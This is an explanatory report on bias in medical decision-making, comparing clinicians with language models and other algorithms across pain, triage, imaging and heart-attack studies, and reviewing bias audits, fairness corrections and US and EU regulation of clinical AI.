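Researchers cannot isolate the effect of a patient's race from hospital records, so Hoffman and colleagues ran an experiment. They gave 222 White medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) two invented cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. For each participant, one patient was Black and the other White. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. They then judged whether 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people were true. Eleven were false, including the claim that Black people have thicker skin.

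About half of the participants rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true, but on average they accepted only about 12% of the false statements. The group as a whole also did not rate the Black and White patients' pain significantly differently. These results therefore do not mean that half of the participants were biased against Black patients.

The differences appeared when the researchers separated participants by their beliefs. Those who held more false beliefs than average, by one standard deviation, rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's and were 15 percentage points less likely to recommend the right treatment for the Black patient. Those who held fewer false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their treatment recommendations were about equally accurate for both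 patients.

The finding on treatment is less secure than the one on ratings. The researchers also analysed the treatment data with two standard models for yes-or-no outcomes, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance in both (P = 0.061 and 0.054). They counted a narcotic painkiller as the "right" treatment because most of the ten experienced physicians they consulted would have prescribed one. The participants were early in their careers. First-year students accepted 15% of the false statements on average and residents 7%, so senior doctors might accept even fewer.

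### Implicit bias

Many people attribute unequal care to implicit bias, attitudes that people do not report and may not notice. Researchers usually measure it by timing how quickly people pair faces with pleasant or unpleasant words. In research on pain that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed, neither these tests nor direct questions about racial attitudes predicted who would show racial bias. They name one exception, a study in which doctors' implicit preference for White people predicted whether they would recommend a clot-dissolving treatment. A hospital therefore could not use such a test to find clinicians who undertreat Black patients' pain.

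Beliefs about social status may matter more than race itself. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that White and Black Americans, including nurses and nursing students, assumed that Black people feel less pain than White people. Later experiments in the paper traced this to perceptions of status and hardship, not to race as such. If clinicians react to signs of status, a test that changes only a patient's race will miss part of their bias. Language models have a similar weakness, since several reacted more strongly to stigmatising notes than to race labels.

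### The same pain cases for trainees and language models

In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) gave Hoffman's cases and statements to the language models GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. To make the answers comparable, they created a "twin" of each of the 222 trainees by including the trainee's age, sex and year of training in the prompt.

| | Median pain rating | False statements accepted |
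|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 8 | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 9% |
| Gemini Pro | 6 | 24% |

Pain ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race or between the trainees and the models. When Deb and Rodman combined the three sets of answers, false beliefs were associated with lower pain ratings for Black patients, and they concluded that this held for models as well as people. For GPT-4, the data hardly support any conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio comparing its pattern with the trainees' ran from 0.00 to more than 1,300.

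The comparison has other weaknesses. Hoffman's materials had been publicly available for years, so the models may have been trained on them. A prompt that describes a 25-year-old student may also lead a model to imitate one, which would make its answers a poor guide to how it advises doctors. Both models are now old, but the 2026 audit of 17 newer ones also found no racial difference in pain ratings that remained after full correction. No clinicians took part in that audit.

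Neither models nor trainees showed an average racial gap in the written pain cases, so these cases give no reason to prefer one over the other on race. Real emergency departments did show a gap, which may come from something the written cases leave out, such as how long the patient waited, whether the patient asked for more medication, or how busy the staff were.

### Doctors and models on the same triage cases

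A larger comparison found that doctors' decisions were steadier than models'. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used cases from patients' online posts, cancer summaries and medical exams. They changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more colourful or more hesitant. Ten physicians and five language models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. Three physicians assessed each version shown to physicians, and no physician saw two versions of the same case.

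GPT-4o gave the reference answer on 91.7% of the original cases, and the physicians did on 90.5%. More colourful language lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 15.9 points for Qwen2.5, a Chinese model. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

Some rewritten cases might have called for a different decision, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same.

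| | Average change in accuracy after rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −14.2 |

This analysis greatly favours the physicians. The researchers kept only cases in which the physicians' majority answer had not changed, which made it almost certain that the physicians' average would barely move. A symmetrical test would also take cases in which a model's answer had stayed the same and check how often the physicians changed theirs.

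The reference answer causes a similar problem, because it was the majority vote of the three physicians who assessed the original case. Each physician was therefore scored against an answer that included their own vote. Three physicians who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree with their own majority 75% of the time. The 90.5% therefore partly measures agreement among physicians, and it can't show whether their decisions were good for patients.

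The models' instability is still a problem, especially the drops of 13 and 14 points, but it is not the same as bias against a group. The headline results show only that the models' answers moved further from the physicians' when the description changed, not whether women or men got worse recommendations. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Knee X-rays and unexplained pain

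The best evidence that a model can expose a bias in human medicine comes from research on knee arthritis. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays radiologists grade the same. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress. Or the grading system, which was developed decades ago in White British populations, might miss some of the damage. The explanation affects treatment, because surgery can help only if the problem is in the knee.

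In 2021 researchers tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from an X-ray. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays and tested it on 11,320 from other patients. Because its labels came from patients rather than doctors, the network could learn about damage that the usual grades overlook. Ridley reports in *Can AI help improve racial disparities in healthcare?* that two American physicians used this study as their example of how AI could reduce disparities.

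Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much of that gap remained when the researchers compared patients with equal knee damage according to each measure.

| Measure of damage | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Model's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

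The model also explained more of the gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the radiologists' grades) and by education (30% against 8%).

The model and the radiologists had different tasks. The model was trained to predict pain, whereas the radiologists had graded arthritis without trying to estimate pain. The study shows that the standard grade measures painful damage poorly, particularly in Black patients, but it does not show that the radiologists themselves judged Black patients unfairly. Neither measure predicted individual patients' pain well. The model accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between patients, and the grades accounted for 10%.

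Because X-ray models can recognise a patient's race, the model might have explained part of the racial gap in pain by detecting who was Black. Two of the team's checks suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The score predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did even within racial groups. The researchers also trained a version on data that included no Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about 21% of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grades did.

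Versions trained on equally large but more diverse data explained 4.9 times as much as the grades. The researchers plausibly credit the extra improvement to the patients' diversity, but removing the Black patients also removed any chance to use race as a shortcut, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

If surgeons chose candidates for knee replacement by severe pain and the model's score, 22% of Black patients' knees could qualify, compared with 11% if they used the radiologists' grades instead of the score. But the researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery. They also could not identify which features of the knee the model was using.

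### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) compared emergency doctors' testing decisions with a model's estimates of which patients were having a heart attack. They found errors in both directions. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and these patients rarely benefited. Doctors also left some high-risk patients untested, and those patients went on to have serious heart problems or die.

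The comparison is hard because doctors see things that the records leave out. A doctor might decide not to test a patient whom the model rates as high-risk if the patient looks well or is too frail for treatment. The researchers therefore checked what happened to the untested patients instead of assuming that the model was right. Doctors also test more patients on some shifts than on others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely due to chance, so the researchers could compare similar patients who had different chances of being tested.

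The results suggest that doctors assess risk too simply and give too much weight to prominent symptoms such as chest pain. This could disadvantage any group whose heart attacks more often cause other symptoms. However, the study was about medical error in general. Its main comparison does not show whether the model would narrow or widen a gap by race or sex, because a model can improve average accuracy and still be less accurate for one group.

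### The case that algorithms are easier to correct

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) contrasts the study of the cost-based score, which he worked on, with his earlier study of hiring. To detect bias among employers, he and a colleague spent months answering real job advertisements with invented résumés. Applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more calls for interview, but this average did not show which firms had discriminated, and nobody had a reliable way to change the managers' behaviour. He writes that implicit bias training has a modest effect at best.

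Examining the health algorithm was a statistical exercise by comparison, and the researchers could build a corrected prototype by changing the outcome it was trained to predict. Mullainathan compares a biased employer to a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people, and the algorithm to a camera whose settings suit only light skin but are much easier to fix.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*. They point out that an algorithm has to be specific. Its developer must choose inputs, training data and an outcome to predict, and an investigator can examine each choice. A doctor who undertreats a patient's pain leaves no similar record of how they decided. Mullainathan adds that people's explanations of their own behaviour change and often come after the fact.

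US hospitals could restore the waiting time that Black transplant candidates had lost under the old kidney formula, because the formula's multiplier was a known number. No hospital could use its records in the same way to identify each patient who would have received pain relief from a less biased doctor.

### Secrecy and slow repairs

The argument depends on the kind of access that Obermeyer's team had and most outsiders lack. According to Chicago Booth, Kleinberg and his co-authors expect companies to resist revealing how their algorithms work, and accept that storing the necessary data can be expensive. Mullainathan's optimism also depends on regulation, including stored data and trained auditors, that he said did not exist in 2019.

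The argument applies less well to language models than to the cost-based score. Anyone with access can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which is impossible with a doctor. But the answers vary between settings, and a model's explanations can leave out the influence of race, as a person's can. Finding the cause of a bias is also harder, because a language model has no single label that an investigator can replace.

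Removing the kidney multiplier required no new technology, but it took decades because the people and institutions responsible for the software were slow to act. Patients may therefore wait a long time to benefit from a correction even when the code is easy to change.

Human bias has also been hard to correct. Young and Matthews report that opioid prescribing in US emergency departments rose after campaigns in the late 1990s to improve pain care, but White patients remained more likely than others to receive an opioid. A fair test of Mullainathan's claim would compare how quickly hospitals reduce a gap by changing software and by changing staff behaviour, but the existing examples are not similar enough for that comparison. They support the narrower claim that an algorithm is easier to correct when someone can examine it, knows what its output should be and has a reason to act.

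Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided participants in the debate into "bias-fixers", who wanted to improve algorithms, and "bias-blockers", who argued that AI had no place in some high-stakes decisions. In medicine, the strength of the blockers' position depends on whether clinicians would treat patients more evenly without AI. It is weakest where clinicians' own judgment is the source of the disparity.

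### Scale and shared mistakes

A biased model can affect far more patients than a biased doctor can, because hundreds of hospitals may use the same model. Its errors are also the same everywhere, so a second opinion offers less protection.

Suppose two clinicians each miss 10% of cases of a disease and make their mistakes independently. Both will miss the disease in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. If both rely on the same model, and it misses 10% of cases, they will both miss those cases, and the second opinion will catch none of them.

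Real clinicians fall between these extremes, because they learn from the same textbooks and often read each other's notes. If each misses a share p of cases and their errors have a correlation of r, then

share that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two clinicians each miss 10% of cases, both will miss the same 1% of cases when their errors are independent, and 3.7% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Relying on the same model pushes that correlation towards 1.

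Shared errors can also preserve a gap between groups that a second opinion would reduce. Suppose clinicians miss 10% of cases in group A and 20% in group B. Two independent opinions reduce these miss rates to 1% and 4%, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 3. If both clinicians follow a model with the same error rates, the gap stays at 10 points.

Hoffman's experiment suggests that differences between doctors can protect patients. Some trainees rated the Black patient's pain too low relative to the White patient's, and others did the reverse, so a patient who saw two of them might find one who took the pain seriously. But many patients get only one opinion, and these differences are little help if that clinician underrates their pain. For them, a model that misses 5% of cases is better than a clinician who misses 10%, even though the model makes the same mistakes wherever it is used.

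Young and Matthews warn that a language model could spread a disparity without the variation that lets people notice an individual clinician's bias. If one doctor in a department of twenty undertreats a group, the other nineteen provide a comparison, which disappears if all twenty follow the same model. But a consistent error is easier to detect statistically once someone pools records from many hospitals, because it does not cancel out. A developer can then correct it for everyone at once, though a bad update can spread just as widely.

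Competition between products may keep patients at different hospitals from all getting the same error. The models in the pain audit differed widely in how often they recommended a high opioid dose for the same patient. A patient's treatment could therefore depend on which product the hospital had bought.

### The appearance of objectivity

People may also trust a computer's number more than a colleague's opinion, and so be less likely to question its bias. The crisis-hotline experiment showed that a model's biased recommendations can sway people's decisions. But it did not test the same biased advice from a human colleague, so it cannot show that the advice is more persuasive when it comes from a computer. Other studies have found that doctors often reject an algorithm's good advice.

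Responsibility is easier to trace when one doctor makes a decision than when several parties contribute to it, as the vendor, the hospital and its doctors did with the cost-based score. Unless a hospital decides in advance who must look for such errors, each party can reasonably assume that another is doing it. The same can happen when several clinicians share a patient's care, so decisions made with and without algorithms differ here in degree.

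### Which side the evidence favours

The table shows how far the main comparisons meet the requirements for a fair test. None compared patients' health with and without the algorithm.

| Task | Same decision? | Outcome independent of clinicians? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating pain in written cases | Yes | None used | No average racial gap in trainees or models |
| Triage of written cases | Yes | No | Doctors steadier when the wording changes |
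| Assessing knee X-rays | No | Yes | Model explains more of the racial gap in pain |
| Testing for heart attacks | Partly | Partly | Model exposes doctors' errors, with no clear result by group |
| Finding disease on chest X-rays | Yes | No | Radiologists more even across groups |

For measuring painful knee damage, the evidence favours the model over the standard grades. For chest X-rays, radiologists did better than the one model they were compared with, although the test was small. Doctors also did better at triage when patients described the same symptoms in different ways, but the size of their advantage is uncertain because the study used their own votes as the standard. For heart attacks, there is a good case that the model would improve accuracy, but it has not been shown to be fairer.

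Higher accuracy does not show that a model is less biased than clinicians. Goh and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial in which doctors handled complex treatment decisions better with a language model than with conventional resources, but no better than the model did alone. That result concerns average performance, and a model could achieve it while giving one group worse advice. Findings of bias in a single model also vary by task. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites one study in which GPT-4 recommended advanced scans less often for underrepresented racial groups, and another that found no significant racial difference in the accuracy of its diagnoses.

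No valid comparison between algorithms and clinicians exists for several common or consequential uses. In the sepsis studies, researchers checked the model's accuracy by race but did not have clinicians predict sepsis in the same patients without the model. The audits that found excessive mental-health referrals for LGBTQIA+ patients did not measure how often doctors at the same hospitals would have made them. Researchers compared SOFA with lotteries and other rules for rationing intensive care, but not with doctors' unaided choices. In these cases, the evidence can show that an algorithm is faulty, but not whether removing it would leave patients better off.

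Triage may be the easiest of these gaps to fill. The Dallas team's test used pairs of real emergency patients and counted the one in each pair who later deteriorated as the right answer, but no doctors took part. Researchers could give emergency doctors the same pairs, with and without the stigmatising descriptions, and count how often they switched to the wrong patient. This would compare doctors and models on the same decision, using an outcome that does not depend on the doctors' own votes.

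## Auditing, correcting and regulating medical AI

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI check at least some of their models for bias, but it is unclear how thoroughly. A full audit examines the decision a system influences, the label it was trained to predict, its errors in each patient group, and its performance once staff rely on it.

### From the decision to the label

Auditors start with the decision that a tool is used to make. Suppose a hospital uses a score to choose which patients a nurse will visit in the week after they go home. The ideal target is a patient's risk of getting worse without a visit, but the score's label records only whether the patient returned to the same hospital within 30 days.

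The auditors then compare the label with the ideal target in each group. Under this label, a patient who went to a different hospital or died at home counts as a success. If poorer patients more often end up at another hospital, the score will rank them too low, and a test against the hospital's own records will not reveal the error. Auditors can detect it by linking a sample of patients to insurance claims and death records. If the label fails this check, the developer should change it, as with the cost-based score, before anyone makes finer measurements.

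### Counting errors in small groups

The next step is to measure missed cases, false alarms and calibration in each group. Small numbers are the main obstacle. If a model's measured sensitivity is s and the group contains n sick patients, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

The table applies this to a measured sensitivity of 80%. The last column shows how many patients the group must have if 5% of them are sick.

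| Sick patients in the group | Margin of error | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 17 points either way | 400 |
| 100 | about 8 points | 2,000 |
| 500 | about 3.5 points | 10,000 |

A model that catches 16 of 20 sick patients could have a true sensitivity anywhere from little more than 60% to well over 90%. Auditors should publish the margin of error next to the result.

Auditing combinations of groups, such as Black women, leaves even fewer patients in each group, but omitting these combinations can hide a serious fault. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in White women and Black men, and 30% in White men and Black women. If the four groups have equal numbers of sick patients, the miss rate is 20% for each sex and each race, so an audit that checked sex and race separately would find no disparity.

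Two sexes, four racial groups and four age bands make 32 combinations. A hospital with 640 sick patients would have an average of 20 in each, and at the usual 5% significance level, one or two of the 32 would look unusual by chance. Auditors can limit this by choosing a few combinations in advance, based on where earlier research found problems. They can also pool records from several hospitals that use the same model, although pooling may hide a fault that occurs at only one of them.

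### Local tests and monitoring

A result from another hospital is a poor substitute for a local test, because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ. A hospital can run a new model silently for some months, calculating scores that staff do not see. Because the scores do not affect treatment, the hospital gets an alert-free baseline, which the evaluation of the second Epic sepsis model lacked.

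The hospital has to keep checking the model after launch, and small groups again make this slow. If ten patients from a group develop the disease each month, it takes over four years to collect 500 cases. After one year, the margin of error is still about 7 points. The hospital can more closely track figures that every patient adds to, such as how often the model flags each group and how much of each group's data is missing. A sudden change in these figures doesn't prove bias, but auditors can use it to decide what to investigate.

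Records of human decisions are also useful in audits. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post on US health policy, reports figures from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%, which means they approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. The figures are not broken down by patient group, but such a breakdown could show whether one group's requests more often depended on clinicians for approval and whether that group waited longer as a result.

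### A separate threshold for each group

The best correction deals with the cause, for example by changing the label, removing race from a formula or retraining an image model. When the cause is unknown or the hospital cannot change the model, two general remedies remain, and both have drawbacks.

One way to correct bias is to use a different threshold for each group. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick in each group, and a measurement fault makes every score in group B 10 points too low.

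| | Threshold | Sick patients found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Group B, same threshold | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| Group B, lower threshold | 40 | 80 | 90 |

Lowering group B's threshold finds 20 more sick patients but adds 45 false alarms. It also treats people at equal risk equally, because a score of 40 in group B indicates the same risk as a score of 50 in group A.

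Separate thresholds are harder to defend if the scores are accurate in both groups. A patient from group B with a score of 45 would get a follow-up test, while a patient from group A with the same score and the same risk would not. Auditors therefore need to check calibration against an outcome they trust before they recommend separate thresholds.

Even a justified group-specific threshold is awkward to use. Staff or software must know each patient's group when the decision is made, and recorded race is crude. Some patients belong to more than one group, so the hospital needs a rule for them. If the hospital later fixes the faulty measurement but forgets to restore the old threshold, it will over-correct. A threshold that depends explicitly on race may also be unlawful, even when it is justified.

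### Making one group worse off

The other general remedy is to equalise errors during training. A developer can add a penalty for the gap in errors between groups, which sacrifices some overall accuracy to make errors more equal. But the penalty shrinks just as much when the model gets worse for the better-served group as when it improves for the other one. If data on the worse-served group are scarce or poor, making the model worse for the better-served group may be the easier way to reduce the penalty.

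Suppose each group has 100 sick patients.

| | Found in group A | Found in group B | Gap | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90 | 75 | 15 | 165 |
| Training that equalises errors | 77 | 76 | 1 | 153 |

The gap almost disappears, but the model finds only one more sick patient in group B and 13 fewer in group A. A developer who published only the gap could present this as a success. Herington and colleagues saw the same levelling down in New York's ventilator rule.

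Defenders of equal error rates can reasonably reply that if a score divides a fixed number of clinic places, a place that group A loses goes to someone else, so equality can bring a real gain to group B. Diagnosis is different, because missing 13 cancers in group A does not help anyone in group B. Defenders can also reply that some of group A's advantage may come from a shortcut that works only in the training data. Giving up that advantage would then do less harm at a new hospital than it does in the table. This is plausible for some image models, but a developer would have to test it on outside data.

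Developers can avoid much of the problem by aiming for a minimum standard instead of equality. They might require the model to find at least 80 of the 100 sick patients in every group, without reducing the 90 it finds in group A. Group B would probably get more false alarms, unless the developer also collected better data. Reports of a fairness correction should give each group's results before and after, because a smaller gap could mean either that one group's results improved or that the other's got worse.

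### What developers disclose

Hospitals can do little of this without information from developers, but most public summaries of FDA-authorised AI devices leave out patients' race or ethnicity, and few validation studies of radiology products give full results for subgroups.

Reporting how well a product worked for each group of patients is much more informative than listing who was in the test. Suppose a summary lists 12% of 400 test patients as Black. If a quarter of those 48 people were sick, any estimate of sensitivity for Black patients would rest on 12 people and have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points.

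STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations for documenting and using datasets in December 2024. Eighteen are for people who compile datasets. They should describe in plain language who is in the data, who is missing and why, and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. The other 11 are for people who use the data to build or test a system. They should identify the groups most at risk of harm, report results for those groups and explain what they did about any gaps. The recommendations are voluntary, and good documentation does not make a dataset representative. But it lets a buyer find out, before using a skin model on patients, that the model was trained on hardly any images of dark skin.

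In a letter to the federal government, the California Department of Justice (2026) described what happens without such information. The state's Attorney General began an inquiry in August 2022 into how hospitals deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals reported relying on vendors' own assessments that the tools were unbiased, and said they generally could not see how the vendors had built the tools. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this had reduced bias. The letter gives no counts, so how common each problem was is unclear.

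### The rule that required 31 disclosures

For a short time, US federal rules required much of this information for one large category of tools: predictive tools supplied by developers of electronic record systems, such as sepsis alerts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these record systems, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required developers to make 31 "source attributes" of each tool available to users from January 2025. These included who had built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it worked and how the developer would monitor it. Several concerned bias directly, such as the steps the developer had taken to make the output fair.

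People often compare these disclosures, also called model cards, to nutrition labels. Both can show poor results without preventing a sale. HTI-1 required developers to manage risks in the tools they supplied, but it did not set a minimum standard of accuracy or fairness.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes the AI disclosures and the risk-management requirement. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the congressional watchdog. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. It decided to remove 14 and revise seven, but kept its plan to end the disclosures.

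The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes ONC, estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that this is the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity. The estimate covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI, so it does not measure the cost of the disclosures.

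### Whether anyone read the labels

ONC explained its reasons most fully in the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the disclosures. ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one, or that the disclosures had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. In 2024 it had predicted that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models, which could save up to $3 billion over ten years. In 2025 it said it had found no sign of these benefits.

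ONC also objected that the rule was uneven because it applied to developers of certified record systems but not to the many other companies that sell health AI, which ONC has no power to regulate. ONC openly gave political reasons as well. HTI-1 had drawn on two executive orders by President Biden, one on racial equity and one on safe AI, and President Trump revoked both in January 2025. A new order directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

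The lack of public evidence that hospitals used the disclosures is a weak argument that they were not useful, because hospitals do not normally publish which documents their purchasing committees read. ONC also published its proposal in December 2025, less than a year after hospitals began to receive the disclosures, and replacing a sepsis model can take longer than a year.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed ending the disclosures. Some said the main readers were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams, not the bedside clinicians ONC had in mind. A committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert has weeks to study its training data, while a clinician responding to the alert has little time to do so. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a further objection, that HTI-1 was the only federal transparency requirement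 for clinical AI in certified record systems, which more than 96% of US hospitals use.

The opponents' evidence is also weak. The California letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. It also says that 36 health systems have tried the coalition's model cards. The survey shows that members of a group that promotes transparency want it, but not that they would make better decisions with it. Neither side has compared hospitals that read the disclosures with hospitals that did not.

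California's more practical suggestion was to revise the disclosures if they were hard to use. A shorter form that kept the results for each patient group, which auditors need most, might have met ONC's complaint about clinicians' time. It would not have resolved the complaint about uneven coverage. Resolving that complaint would require Congress or another agency to extend the duty to other companies.

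Record-system developers had pressed for the change, calling the unequal treatment "simply unacceptable" in a letter that ONC quoted. The EHR Association (2026), which represents these developers, welcomed several of ONC's adjustments when the final rule came out, though it did not single out the AI provisions in its short statement.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for all 31 attributes at purchase and with every update. This should work for a large health system with lawyers and data scientists. A small rural hospital has much less bargaining power and may have nobody to interpret the answers. Without a common requirement, vendors can give different buyers different information, which makes products harder to compare.

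### The duty not to discriminate

When ONC issued the final rule, it argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The nondiscrimination rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS applied the ban specifically to "patient care decision support tools". Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that these include flowcharts, equations and calculators as well as AI, so the rule also covers kidney formulas and crisis standards of care.

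Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. They had to comply by 1 May 2025.

The duty falls on the user of a tool. Some organisations asked HHS to make developers share the liability, or to hold them strictly liable, but HHS declined, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. A hospital can therefore be responsible for bias in a tool even if the vendor refuses to reveal how the tool works. The disclosures under HTI-1 would have helped the hospital find out which inputs a tool used and how the developer had tested for bias.

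The wording about inputs leaves a serious gap. The cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a hospital searching for tools with race as an input would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for it. The same applies to a language model that reacts to a stigmatising note rather than to the patient's recorded race.

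The Section 1557 rule was still in force in December 2026, but in a narrower form. On 1 June, HHS (2026) announced that a federal court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* and that its "core protections" still applied. Without those provisions, the rule is a weaker basis for challenging a model that sends transgender patients for unnecessary mental-health assessments, which was one of the larger effects in the language-model audits.

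A second change may matter more for racial bias. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that on 24 July 2026 HHS removed liability for disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Disparate impact is a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone intended it, and most of the algorithmic bias that researchers have measured is of this kind. The change did not repeal the duty on decision tools. But because Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, HHS may be less willing to act against a tool unless someone meant to discriminate.

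Enforcement was already uncertain. As the 2025 deadline approached, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that HHS had removed several online compliance guides and was going through a large reorganisation. A hospital still has good reason to obey the rule, since a later administration could enforce it more strictly.

### What the FDA covers

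The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device, which includes most programs that interpret scans. A 2016 law excludes some software that only supports a clinician's decision, if it does not analyse images and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Many predictive tools in record systems therefore fall outside FDA review. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the main federal protection left after HTI-5.

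The FDA has mostly relied on recommendations for the tools it does review. In draft guidance from January 2025, it advised makers of AI devices to test them on data that represent the intended patients and to report performance by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Such guidance is not binding, though a company that ignores it risks delay.

The FDA is still working out how to regulate generative AI. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reported in August that the agency had published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks" and potential in patient care. The paper proposes rating a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains a leaflet would rank low on both scales, and a system that orders treatment without waiting for a doctor would rank high.

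The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, calls the two scales a meaningful advance in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks the FDA not to extend them to software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. The scales could miss bias if the FDA applied them only to the average patient. A wrong answer about a mild rash may do little harm on average but serious harm to a group whose skin cancers the model mistakes for rashes. These questions remain open because a discussion paper creates no duties.

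### State consumer law

States can take action against vendors, which the Section 1557 rule generally does not regulate directly. California's Attorney General issued a legal advisory in 2025 on how the state's existing laws apply to AI in health care. The Texas Attorney General settled with a health AI developer over false claims about its products. The California letter cites that case as evidence that hospitals need reliable information.

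Consumer law is useful against a company that advertises a tool as accurate for everyone when its own tests show otherwise, but less so against one that makes no claims about fairness. Ending mandatory disclosure could also weaken state enforcement, because vendors that publish less give investigators fewer statements to test.

### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to do more of the work before a product reaches patients. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must approve under EU device law. This covers most software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

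Developers of high-risk systems must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients, examine the data for biases that could harm health or cause discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The Act lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, under strict safeguards. This helps in countries where hospitals rarely record ethnicity, because measuring a gap between groups requires knowing who belongs to each. Developers must also, where appropriate, state in the instructions for use how well the system performs for particular groups, and guard against feedback loops in systems that continue to learn.

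Hospitals must also assign trained people to oversee a high-risk system, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs could give auditors the record of recommendations they need, although six months is too short to judge how the system performs on a rare disease in a small group.

None of these duties yet applies to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028, and to set 2 December 2027 for uses on the separate list that includes emergency triage. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law would also remove medical devices from the Act's direct requirements and regulate their AI mainly through the device rules. Meanwhile, the existing device regulations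 require manufacturers to show that a product is safe and performs as intended, but lack the Act's detailed rules on biased data.
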